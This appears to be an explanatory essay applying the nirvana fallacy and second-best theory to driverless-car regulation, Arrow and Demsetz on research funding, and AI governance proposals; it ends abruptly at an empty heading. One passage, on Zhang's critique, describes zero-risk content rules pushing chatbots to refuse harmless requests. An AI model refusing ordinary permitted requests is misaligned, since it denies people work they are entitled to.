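# Comparing Imperfect AI Alignment and Governance Proposals with Their Realistic Alternatives

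## Judging a flawed option against what would replace it: driverless cars

Driverless cars still crash, and some of their crashes kill people. A government deciding whether to allow them needs to know how often they crash and what people would do without them. People would mostly drive themselves or hire a driver, and human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans every year.

Proposals for making artificial intelligence (AI) safe raise the same kind of question. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Current methods reduce bad behaviour without ruling it out. AI governance covers the laws, company policies and international agreements that determine who may build or use powerful AI systems, and on what conditions. Almost any of these rules would also fail to prevent some harm. Whether that is a reason to reject a rule depends on what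 would replace it.

The baseline is the situation against which someone measures a proposal's effects. For driverless cars, it is usually the current crash rate of human drivers. A realistic alternative is an option that identifiable people could carry out, and plausibly would, if the proposal failed. If a state refused every driverless taxi permit, riders could call a taxi with a driver, and presumably many would. A driverless car that never hits anyone is not a realistic alternative, because no company can build one. Rejecting the real car because it falls short of the flawless one is an example of the nirvana fallacy, which takes its name from a 1969 article by the economist Harold Demsetz.

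People can accept all this and still disagree about the test a car should pass. An absolute standard sets a fixed limit on risk, such as one death per billion miles, regardless of how safe other drivers are. The other common test measures marginal risk, the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. A car that kills people can pass this test if the drivers it replaces would have killed more. An absolute standard can keep a fairly good car off the road while worse drivers stay on it. But a marginal test can approve anything slightly better than a bad status quo, and accepted risk may creep upwards if each step is compared only with the last one (baseline drift).

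### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, compared a rule that lets consumers buy driverless cars once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with stricter rules that require the cars to be 75% or 90% safer. Their model projects road deaths over time under each rule. Its inputs include how quickly buyers replace their old cars, how quickly driverless cars improve, how much more people drive once they have them, and whether ordinary cars also get safer. Nobody could know those values in advance, so Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 different futures.

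RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of these futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. Most buyers are wary, and driverless cars take 40 years to account for 80% of all miles travelled. But the cars improve with experience on the road, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer than the human drivers of 2017. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other future, regulators insist on near-perfection and the cars arrive in 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, and they reach the 80% mark in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about half a million fewer than in the first future.

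Most of that gap comes from lost time. The software also learns from miles driven, so a rule that keeps the cars off the road slows the improvement that regulators are waiting for.

Over the short term, early release also saved more lives in nearly all of the other futures. It saved thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over the long term, Kalra and Groves found no future in which waiting led to fewer deaths, though in some futures the two policies led to about the same number.

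Kalra thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between", and did not conclude that regulators should admit any car that beats the average driver. A crash by even a fairly safe driverless car might set off a backlash that halts the industry, which Kalra thought could cause the greatest loss of life of all. Any threshold would also have been hard to apply, because in 2017 nobody had an accepted method for telling whether a given car was 10% safer than a human driver, or safer at all. Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving start-up, Nuro, when the report came out; RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced it.

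### Waymo's record, and who counts as a comparable driver

Driverless cars reached the American public in 2020, as taxis in Phoenix rather than as cars for sale. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, ran the service. Through June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

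Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where its taxis run, excluding freeways. They weighted this rate towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts see more crashes than quiet ones. They also raised the human injury count, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the researchers could not adjust for this because they had no mileage data by time of day.

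The "comparable" driver is therefore an average of everyone on those streets, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, and the average is the right comparison for that purpose. But the comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough. Waymo judges that separately before each software release by asking whether any unreasonable risk remains, which is closer to an absolute standard.

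An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made the comparison differently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) left the human count as the police recorded it and limited the driverless count to comparable crashes. The researchers read the reports on 977 incidents and kept only crashes on public roads that, in their judgement, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% below the human rate.

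Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate for human drivers. The gap is wider in San Francisco, where the IIHS team estimates 1.27 and Waymo estimates 6.71, partly because the team averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland. Yet the team found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the company's own result. That agreement is better evidence than either result alone. It also shows that a crash rate means little unless we know how it was calculated.

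There are still reasons for caution. Almost half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though perhaps also a real benefit. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so the cars now on the road may differ from the ones that drove many of those miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, made this point in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

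Deaths are harder to judge than injuries. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while American drivers average one death per 80 million or so. Waymo's raw rate is worse, but two crashes are too few to support a rate, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Waymo's head of safety research agrees that the mileage does not yet allow statistical conclusions about deaths alone, and the engineer Phil Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Until then, the claim that Waymo's cars save lives is an inference from serious injuries, though it seems a reasonable one.

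### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101. Another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, and Waymo's corrections had not worked. Waymo says the latest incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has since paused driverless freeway rides in every city, for the second time in a year.

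The DMV's order is probably not an example of the nirvana fallacy, which here would mean punishing a car for its flaws when the alternative is worse. The 82% figure comes from a human benchmark that covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. The DMV was also responding to a specific danger to road workers inside a closure, which a first round of fixes had failed to remove. It chose a narrower order than a general ban, and Sataua reports that Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. The order does harm if some riders now take the freeway with a human driver who is more dangerous than the Waymo would have been. Measuring that harm would require a freeway comparison like the one for city streets.

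Some critics reject human drivers as the baseline. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the proper comparison is with public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. Zipper would also compare robotaxis with devices that stop drivers from speeding, limits on the size of SUVs, and safer street design. Many of these measures are cheap, and all have a better-established record. Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a cyclist or pedestrian death.

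These are real options, but cities can pursue them and still allow Waymo, as Zipper accepts, and refusing a permit does not fund a bus line. His better argument is that officials who expect driverless cars to solve the problem may put off unpopular measures, such as narrowing roads, that would save lives sooner. That would be a case of false reassurance, the harm done when a partial measure makes people stop seeking a better one.

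### A worked example: early release against waiting

We can make Kalra's worry about a backlash precise with some invented numbers. Suppose human drivers in some country cause 100 deaths a year. The driverless cars available now would cause 80 if they did all the driving, and better ones, available in five years, would cause 10. Assume that driverless cars take over all the driving as soon as the government allows them. The table gives deaths over ten years, first without a backlash and then with one that delays the better cars by three years while the early cars stay on the road.

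| Policy | Years 1–5 | Years 6–8 | Years 9–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the better cars | 500 | 30 | 20 | 550 |
| Release now, no backlash | 400 | 30 | 20 | 450 |
| Release now, better cars three years late | 400 | 240 | 20 | 660 |

Without a backlash, early release saves 100 lives. With a three-year delay it costs 110 more than waiting would have. The break-even point lies where the delay uses up the early gain. Releasing now saves 20 lives a year for five years, and each year without the better cars costs 70, the difference between 80 and 10. So the break-even delay is 100/70, or about 1.4 years. In general, if human drivers cause $h$ deaths a year, the early cars $a$ and the later cars $b$, and the wait is $T$ years, the break-even delay is

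$$d = \frac{T(h-a)}{a-b}$$

The formula implies that if the early cars are only a little better than people and the later ones are expected to be excellent, even a short delay in the later cars' arrival makes early release the worse choice. But early release can also make the better cars arrive sooner, as it does in RAND's model. If experience on the road brought them forward by a year, the total for releasing now would fall from 450 to 380.

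Traffic matters as well. Zipper points out that if driverless cars are 20% safer per mile but lead to 30% more driving, total crashes go up by 4%. Put that into the example and the early cars cause 104 deaths a year instead of 80, and the better ones 13 instead of 10. Releasing now then costs 585 lives against 565 for waiting, with no backlash at all. (People would get more travel in exchange, which a count of deaths ignores.)

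Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary; the taxi then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Waymo, meanwhile, went from about 70,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. The backlash therefore fell mainly on the companies involved, and in Cruise's case it was partly a response to the company's lack of candour. These two cases are not enough to predict how long a delay the next bad crash would cause.

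The example shows that a sound comparison has to include how each option affects later options, as well as how the options compare today. Allowing the early cars can be the wrong choice even if it means 80 deaths instead of 100, because it affects when better cars arrive and how much people drive.

### Why driverless cars are an easy case

Despite these complications, driverless cars are among the easiest cases for this kind of comparison. State agencies record human crashes and miles driven, which provides a measured baseline, although researchers disagree about how to adjust it. The harm from any one crash is limited to the people at the scene. Mistakes can also be corrected. California took Waymo off its freeways within a week of the Route 101 incident, and it can let the cars back on once Waymo shows that they recognise construction zones.

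Disputes about advanced AI often lack all three of these advantages. Systems that do not exist yet have no accident rate. Some of the feared harms would affect a great many people at once, and some decisions, such as publishing a model for anyone to copy, are nearly irreversible. People still have to compare each proposal with what would replace it, but they must base much of the comparison on arguments and indirect evidence, whereas the road-safety researchers had police reports and mileage tables.

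## Arrow and Demsetz on who should fund invention

Economists in the 1960s also lacked good measurements when they argued about who should pay for research, because nobody could count the inventions a country had failed to make. Kenneth Arrow argued that markets would pay for too little research and that governments or other non-profit bodies should make up the difference. Harold Demsetz replied that Arrow had judged real markets against an ideal without judging real governments the same way. His reply became the standard statement of comparative institutional analysis, the practice of choosing between real institutions (markets, governments, courts, firms) by comparing how each would perform, failures included.

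### Why Arrow expected too little research

Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treats invention as the production of information and gives three reasons why a competitive market would produce too little of it.

One problem is risk. Arrow imagined an economy where people could trade "commodity-options", which are contracts to deliver goods only if some uncertain event happens, such as wheat if the rainfall is good. Firms there could sell off their risks and back any project with a high enough expected return. Real economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Insurance also weakens people's incentive to prevent the losses it covers, a problem economists call moral hazard. A warehouse owner fully insured against fire takes less care, and an inventor insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large company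 can reduce its risk by funding many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

The second reason is indivisibility. A discovery costs the same to make whether one person uses it or a million do, and passing it on costs very little. Society therefore gets the most from it when everyone can have it free, but then nobody earns anything by making it. If the inventor charges a fee, some people who would have benefited go without.

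The third is that inventors cannot capture all the benefits of their work. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. Patents help only partly. Suppose a researcher finds that some metal resists high heat. In principle, everyone who uses the metal for that reason owes a fee, and so does any chemist who gets the idea of testing related metals. No workable patent law could collect all those fees. The problem is worst for basic research, which is used mainly as an input to other research.

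Arrow also compared what an inventor could earn with what the invention was worth. His argument can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose buyers take $100 - P$ thousand units of a product at a price of $P$ dollars, and an invention cuts the cost of each unit from $60 to $50. Before the invention, competing firms sell 40,000 units at $60. The inventor can charge them a royalty of up to $10 a unit, earning $400,000. (A monopolist that already controlled the industry would gain only $225,000 from the same invention, because it sells fewer units.) If firms could use the invention free and sold at the new cost of $50, buyers would gain $450,000. So if the invention cost $430,000 to develop, it would be worth having, but nobody would develop it for profit.

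Arrow concluded that a free-enterprise economy would underinvest in research "as compared with an ideal", and that reaching the optimal amount would require funding from the government or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

### Demsetz's three fallacies

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, called this way of reasoning the nirvana approach (most economists now call it the nirvana fallacy). In a passage reproduced on the Conversable Economist blog, he allows an analyst to measure every practical option against an ideal and choose the one that comes closest. The comparison goes wrong when only one option is measured against the ideal. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach was especially prone to three fallacies, and he found all of them in Arrow.

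Demsetz used the phrase "the grass is always greener" to criticize Arrow's conclusion about government finance. Arrow had explained at length how markets fail, but that doesn't show whether a government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, compares Arrow to a skating judge who watches the first of two contestants and then awards the prize to the second. Demsetz did consider how government would perform. He argued that officials dislike risk too, and that politicians particularly dislike the risk of losing an election. For example, a better postal service seemed technically possible and economically promising, yet politicians held back from changes that might put postal workers out of a job.

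Demsetz aimed his charge of "the free lunch" at Arrow's passage on commodity-options. Arrow observed that real economies lack these markets and called the resulting allocation of risk non-optimal. Demsetz answered that such markets cost money to run, and that if they cost more than people would gain by spreading their risks, the economy is better off without them. In the invention example, it would be the same mistake to count the gain from public funding as $20,000, the difference between $450,000 and $430,000, because that leaves out the cost of collecting and administering the money. If that cost is another 10%, or $43,000, the public ends up worse off.

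"People could be different" concerns Arrow's remarks on moral hazard and on the dislike of risk. Arrow considered it a defect that some risks go uninsured because insurance makes people careless. Demsetz saw carelessness as a cost of providing insurance, like the cost of employees who shirk when unsupervised. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Insurance looks inefficient only when compared with an imaginary version in which insured people stay just as careful. Demsetz also thought that an efficient economy has to take people's dislike of risk into account.

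### What survives of Arrow's case

Demsetz was right that a market's failure does not prove that government funding would be better. But Arrow had also considered the problems with government funding. In his last pages, he asks how officials would decide how much to spend and prevent waste. He admits that contracts that repay a researcher's costs regardless of the result invite abuse, and he cites an argument by his RAND colleague Charles Hitch that governments shy away from risky inventions. Demsetz acknowledged this discussion but complained that it had not led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market.

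Hitch's comment, printed with Arrow's paper, is closer to what Demsetz wanted. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes for the Army Air Corps at their own expense, and the company whose prototype flew best won a production contract. By the time Hitch wrote, the Air Force usually chose a winner from drawings and then paid the development costs. Companies therefore had good reason to exaggerate what their designs could do, and the winner faced no further competition. Hitch thought this was seriously wasteful. He also understood why the old system had ended. A new aircraft or missile could now cost up to $2 billion to develop, and no company could risk that much.

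Arrow's alternative also existed in practice. Universities, governments and private donors already carried out most basic research, and public money had long supported work in agriculture, medicine and aeronautics. But he had no measurement of how well they had done. His case seems strongest for basic research, where inventors capture the least of the value of their work and charging for results does the most damage. A government that pays for a discovery and then publishes it avoids that damage, but taxes are higher and some projects are badly chosen.

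Later theory also gave Arrow some support on moral hazard. In *Information and economic efficiency*, Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1994) showed that under their assumptions a market with moral hazard is inefficient, and they identified what a government can do about it that the market cannot. Other economists had reached the opposite result from different assumptions. Moral hazard may be a cost like any other, as Demsetz held, but a government can sometimes reduce that cost.

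### From Coase to Williamson

The warning was older than Demsetz. In 1912, the British economist Arthur Pigou wrote that it was not enough to contrast private enterprise with the best that "economists in their studies can imagine" (quoted in Fabella and Fabella, 2016, *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*). Economists nevertheless came to associate Pigou with the idea that a well-chosen tax can correct a market failure, and many forgot his doubts about the governments that would choose the tax.

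Ronald Coase attacked that tradition in 1960. One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks that burn the crops beside the track. If the railway does not have to pay for the damage, it runs two trains a day. In a year they provide transport worth $250, use $100 of resources and burn $120 of crops. Farmers also abandon some land near the line, which costs $160 in lost crops but frees $150 of resources for use elsewhere. Society gains $20 overall. If the law makes the railway pay, farmers plant right up to the track, because they receive the price of the crop whether it burns or not. The damage per train doubles and the railway closes because it can no longer cover its costs, so a rule that seems obviously fair eliminates the $20 gain.

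The rule would have been a good one if the numbers had been different. Coase argued that economists should add up everything that changes under each arrangement, since correcting one defect may cause greater harm elsewhere. The theory of the second best treats this problem more generally. In 1964 he described the choice as between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures". Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2013), credits Coase with the first useful measure for comparing them, transaction costs, which are roughly the costs of making and enforcing agreements.

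The legal scholar Neil Komesar added courts to the comparison. His *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) compares markets, legislatures and courts by asking who takes part in each and how hard it is for them to do so. A thousand residents who each lose a little from a factory's smoke have little reason to organise, which keeps them from bargaining with the factory, lobbying the legislature or suing. Komesar concluded that institutions tend to fail together, often for the same reasons. Anyone who finds a failure in one should therefore expect some version of it in the others.

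Komesar later applied the method to landowners who lose money when a government restricts the use of their land. The scholar Richard Epstein wanted courts to award them compensation much more often. As Cole recounts, Komesar objected that most such restrictions result from pressure by small interest groups, which would have even less reason to hold back if taxpayers paid the compensation. He added that the courts would need to grow enormously to hear all the claims. Komesar thought most landowners might be better off putting up with the legislature.

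Oliver Williamson, another Nobel laureate, turned the approach into a test, which he called remediableness. An existing practice counts as inefficient only if someone can describe a better feasible alternative and put it into effect with an expected net gain. Write $W(r)$ for social welfare under the existing arrangement, $W(h)$ for welfare under the proposed one, and $T$ for the cost of introducing the new arrangement and keeping it going. A textbook finds a market failure whenever $W(h) > W(r)$. Williamson's test requires

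$$W(h) - T > W(r)$$

Fabella and Fabella point out that $T$ depends on which government does the work. A market that fails in Berlin by the textbook definition also fails in Djibouti, but the answers can differ under Williamson's test. The invention discussed earlier fails that test when the government's overhead is 10%, but a government that could raise and spend the money with an overhead of 3%, or $12,900, would come out about $7,000 ahead.

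### Objections to the method

Cole accuses Demsetz of breaking his own rule. In a 1967 article, two years before his reply to Arrow, Demsetz set out to compare common and private ownership of land. He examined the costs of getting a community to manage shared land, and raised them by assuming that every member must agree to any change, but did not estimate the cost of dividing the land into private plots. Cole calls this a perfect example of the nirvana approach. He argues that the analysis could not support Demsetz's conclusion about the virtues of private ownership, but does not claim that the conclusion was wrong. Cole's criticism applies to one article and does not undermine the method, but it suggests that someone who knows the rule can still easily examine only the option he dislikes.

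A more damaging objection is that remediableness can make whatever exists look efficient. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes close to doing this. Suppose a factory's pollution does $125,000 of damage to a neighbour, and the factory could stop it by spending $100,000. A deal between them would create a gain of $25,000. If they make no deal, the article reasons, then arranging one must cost at least $25,000. But this infers the cost from the lack of a deal, so inaction could never count as evidence of a problem. The Fraser Institute reasons similarly when it calls the absence of many commodity options a market success. It also mentions that the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, four years after Demsetz wrote. Somebody had to think of the exchange and set it up, so its absence in 1969 did not prove that it wasn't worth having.

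Defenders of the test can partly answer this objection. Williamson wrote that such a practice is "presumed" efficient, and a critic can overturn the presumption by describing something better that people could carry out. The factory and its neighbour may also be unable to solve a problem that a regulator could solve cheaply, so their failure to agree does not settle what a government should do. Still, the presumption favours the existing arrangement whenever nobody has yet worked out a replacement. Hitch saw this difficulty in 1962. He thought it useless to complain about cost-plus contracts without a practical alternative, and said economists needed to invent one.

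The philosopher Heath (2025), in *Hussain on the Market*, argues that a critique of capitalism must identify a problem that some other feasible system would not share, because otherwise it is only a complaint about the human condition. Applying this test requires deciding which systems are feasible. *Government as economic actor*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, sets three conditions for a government to fix a problem: the policy has to work, the government has to be capable of running it, and the people who control policy have to want it.

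That last condition lets powerful people protect arrangements that benefit them. If they can block every reform, no reform is feasible and the existing arrangement passes Williamson's test. A reasonable reply is to keep the three conditions separate and say whose refusal makes an option infeasible. A campaigner deciding which bill to support has to take a hostile legislature as given, but a legislator can't, because his own vote is part of the obstacle. Political obstacles also change after elections and scandals, so a judgement about feasibility should state when it was made.

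### Zhang's case against "nirvana" AI governance

In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang applies Demsetz's three fallacies to proposals for regulating AI. Zhang finds "the grass is always greener" in calls for people to oversee automated decisions, whose supporters often list the machine's faults but say little about the faults of the person who would check it. One of Zhang's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly and so depends on the raters' own opinions. Zhang makes the same complaint about licensing and compulsory audits. Supporters of these measures show that companies chase profit, but they also need to show that a government would do better, given its limited expertise and slow reactions.

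Zhang's example of the free-lunch fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. Zhang reads its long list of forbidden content as a zero-risk standard that no company can meet and that pushes chatbots to refuse harmless requests. Zhang's examples of the "people could be different" fallacy are proposals to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth and rules that require AI systems to explain their decisions. People themselves often speak carelessly, and they can hide their real reasons behind a good explanation.

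The complaint about zero-risk rules is sound, since every refused request has a downside that someone should weigh. The other examples are weaker. Lawmakers can impose a duty to tell the truth without assuming that nobody will speak carelessly, just as they can set a speed limit without assuming that nobody will speed. There can also be good reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person. One system may make the same kind of decision about millions of people, so a hidden error in it can affect far more of them than one official's prejudice. Zhang is right that regulators should not demand an explanation that no system can give, but showing that humans are opaque too does not settle how much explanation to require.

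The essay's discussion of company self-regulation does not meet the essay's own standard. Zhang writes that self-regulation "sometimes proves effective", and that under enough market pressure companies will keep making their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The support for this is one of Zhang's own articles and two chapters of a book whose subtitle is critical of "free market mythology". The essay does not compare harms under self-regulation with harms under licensing or audits. Zhang adds that self-regulation works best when users can see the improvement, but many of the harms that worry regulators are invisible to users or fall on other people.

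One of Zhang's examples even counts against self-regulation. After Google tuned its Gemini chatbot to be more inclusive, the chatbot produced pictures of Black Vikings and a female pope. Zhang offers this as a case of too much human intervention, but the people who intervened worked for Google, and no regulator had told them to intervene.

Zhang says the essay criticises the reasoning behind AI proposals without rejecting any particular proposal. Most of the essay holds up when read that way. Supporters of licensing ought to explain why officials would do the job well, but supporters of self-regulation ought to explain why companies would, and Zhang hardly does so.

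### What Green found about human oversight

A footnote in Zhang's essay cites the legal scholar Ben Green as finding that "people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". Green found the opposite. The quoted words come from the abstract of *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), where Green uses them to state an assumption that policymakers had failed to examine. The footnote is probably a mistake, because Green's actual finding would have helped Zhang's argument.

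Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that an official must remain free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green then reviewed research on whether people can do what these policies require, and concluded that the great majority of it suggests they cannot. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, which led to more people in jail. Explaining an algorithm's advice sometimes made people trust it more even when it was wrong. But staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their algorithm's errors.

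Green also argues that these policies do harm by giving officials and the public a false sense of security about flawed systems. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. This false reassurance is serious because the promise of human review helped to justify using the system.

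Green wants an agency to justify each algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the people who are supposed to oversee it can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. Green does not recommend that governments drop human review and rely on algorithms alone, or that they give up algorithms altogether. The proposed process is more demanding than what most governments now have, and it does not support leaving the matter to companies.

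Demsetz's question also applies to Green's proposal. One model for it is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. Green describes the procedure but gives no evidence on how well the council has judged the requests. Councillors might approve poor systems as readily as judges and police officers accept poor advice. Finding out would require comparing the systems that such councils approved and rejected with those that agencies adopted elsewhere.

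## The theory of the second best: when a partial fix makes things worse

Coase's railway example showed that correcting one obvious fault can leave society worse off. In 1956, four years before Coase wrote, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster of the London School of Economics had proved a general result about such partial corrections. When at least one condition for the ideal outcome cannot be met, the best outcome still attainable is called the second best. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that reaching it may require breaking other conditions for the ideal, including ones that a government could easily satisfy.

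Demsetz argued against rejecting a real option because it falls short of an ideal. Someone who accepts this can still wrongly assume that the option with the fewest flaws must be the best, which is the mistake Lipsey and Lancaster had in mind.

### A monopolist that pollutes

Suppose a single company makes all the cement in a region. Buyers take $Q$ tonnes when the price is $P = 100 - Q$ dollars. Each tonne costs the company 20 dollars to make and does 30 dollars of damage to the neighbours' health, so its full cost to society is 50. The people who buy the $Q$ tonnes value them at $100Q - Q^2/2$ in total. Subtracting the full cost gives social welfare:

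$$W = 50Q - \frac{Q^2}{2}$$

The price, the company's profit and any tax cancel out in the welfare total, because they only move money from one person to another. Welfare peaks at 1,250, when output is 50 tonnes and the last tonne is worth exactly what it costs society.

The company departs from this ideal in two ways. It ignores the pollution, which makes it produce too much, and it restricts supply to keep the price up, which makes it produce too little. Selling one more tonne brings in only $100 - 2Q$, because the company has to lower its price on all the others. It therefore stops at 40 tonnes, where this extra revenue equals its own cost of 20 per tonne. Welfare is 1,200, close to the maximum, because the two faults nearly cancel out.

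Suppose the government breaks up the monopoly but does nothing about the pollution. Competition pushes the price down to 20 and output up to 80 tonnes. Buyers pay less, but the last 30 tonnes cost society more than they are worth, and welfare falls to 800. If the government leaves the monopoly alone and taxes each tonne by 30, the company's cost per tonne rises to 50 and it cuts output to 25 tonnes. It was already producing less than the ideal amount, so welfare falls to 937.5. If the government does both, output settles at 50 tonnes and welfare rises to 1,250.

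While the monopoly lasts, even a very small pollution tax does some harm. A government that could use only the tax system would do best to pay the company 20 dollars a tonne, which would raise output to 50. This is the opposite of the right policy in a competitive market, which would be to tax the pollution. Few governments would want to subsidise a polluter, and the example ignores the cost of raising the money.

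The American cement industry resembles this example. In *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016) assessed several ways of limiting the industry's greenhouse gas emissions. They found that a policy could lower welfare even if it made companies bear the full cost of the damage. One reason, as in the example, is that companies with market power already produce too little and the policy makes them produce less, a problem the economist James Buchanan described in 1969. The other is that foreign producers not covered by the policy take over some of the sales, so their emissions offset part of the reduction at home. An AI developer that pauses alone may have a similar problem with its rivals. In their 2012 working paper, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan found that policies designed to limit both effects could still raise welfare.

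### Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem

Lipsey came to the idea through customs unions, which are groups of countries that drop tariffs on each other's goods but keep them on everyone else's. Suppose a country can buy a machine for $100 from the cheapest foreign supplier or for $110 from its neighbour. With a 20% tariff on both, the machines cost $120 and $132, so buyers choose the cheapest supplier. If the country drops only the tariff on its neighbour, buyers switch to the neighbour and pay $110. They save $10, but the government loses $20 in revenue, so removing this trade barrier leaves the country $10 worse off on each machine.

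*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts how Lipsey, reading about such cases one morning, told Lancaster that several economists were discovering the same theorem in different forms. Lancaster had long wondered why people insisted on satisfying a few conditions for an optimum when they could never satisfy them all. By Lipsey's account, Lancaster had a general proof that afternoon.

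The proof describes an economy that makes $n$ goods in quantities $x_1, \ldots, x_n$. A function $F(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ gives the welfare that people get from them, and a constraint $\Phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = 0$ describes which combinations the economy can produce. To find the highest attainable welfare, the usual method is to set the derivatives of $F - \lambda\Phi$ to zero:

$$F_i - \lambda \Phi_i = 0 \quad \text{for each good } i$$

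Here $F_i$ is the extra welfare from a little more of good $i$, $\Phi_i$ is the productive capacity it uses up, and $\lambda$ is the value of that capacity. Dividing each condition by the one for good $n$ removes $\lambda$:

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{\Phi_i}{\Phi_n}$$

The left side is the rate at which people would swap good $n$ for good $i$, and the right side is the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. If people would give up two loaves for a bottle of wine, and making the bottle means baking only one loaf fewer, the economy should make more wine. At the ideal, no such opportunity remains for any pair of goods.

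Lipsey and Lancaster then supposed that something keeps this condition from holding for good 1. A tax that nobody can repeal would do it, and so would a monopolist's mark-up:

$$\frac{F_1}{F_n} = k\,\frac{\Phi_1}{\Phi_n}, \qquad k \neq 1$$

For a 10% tax on good 1, $k$ is 1.1. The best attainable point now has to respect this equation as well, so the function to maximise becomes

$$F - \beta\Phi - \mu\left(\frac{F_1}{F_n} - k\,\frac{\Phi_1}{\Phi_n}\right)$$

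Write $H_i$ for the effect of a little more of good $i$ on the expression in brackets. Setting the derivatives to zero and dividing as before gives, for every other good,

$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{\Phi_i + (\mu/\beta)H_i}{\Phi_n + (\mu/\beta)H_n}$$

The old condition holds again only if the $H$ terms vanish or cancel out. In general they do neither, because people who buy more of good $i$ usually change how much they buy of good 1, whose price is wrong. A planner has to account for that side effect, which the ideal rule leaves out. In Lipsey and Lancaster's words, the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

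Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017) gives a numerical example with three goods, X, Y and Z, which consumers value equally. Y carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove. With no other tax, people buy too little Y and too much X and Z. A small tax on Z shifts some of their spending back to Y, but it also makes them buy too little Z compared with X. The best compromise is a 4.8% tax on Z. Abolishing the tax on Z would be right in an ideal economy, but here it lowers welfare if the tax is below 9.8% and raises welfare if the tax is higher.

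### When piecemeal repair is safe

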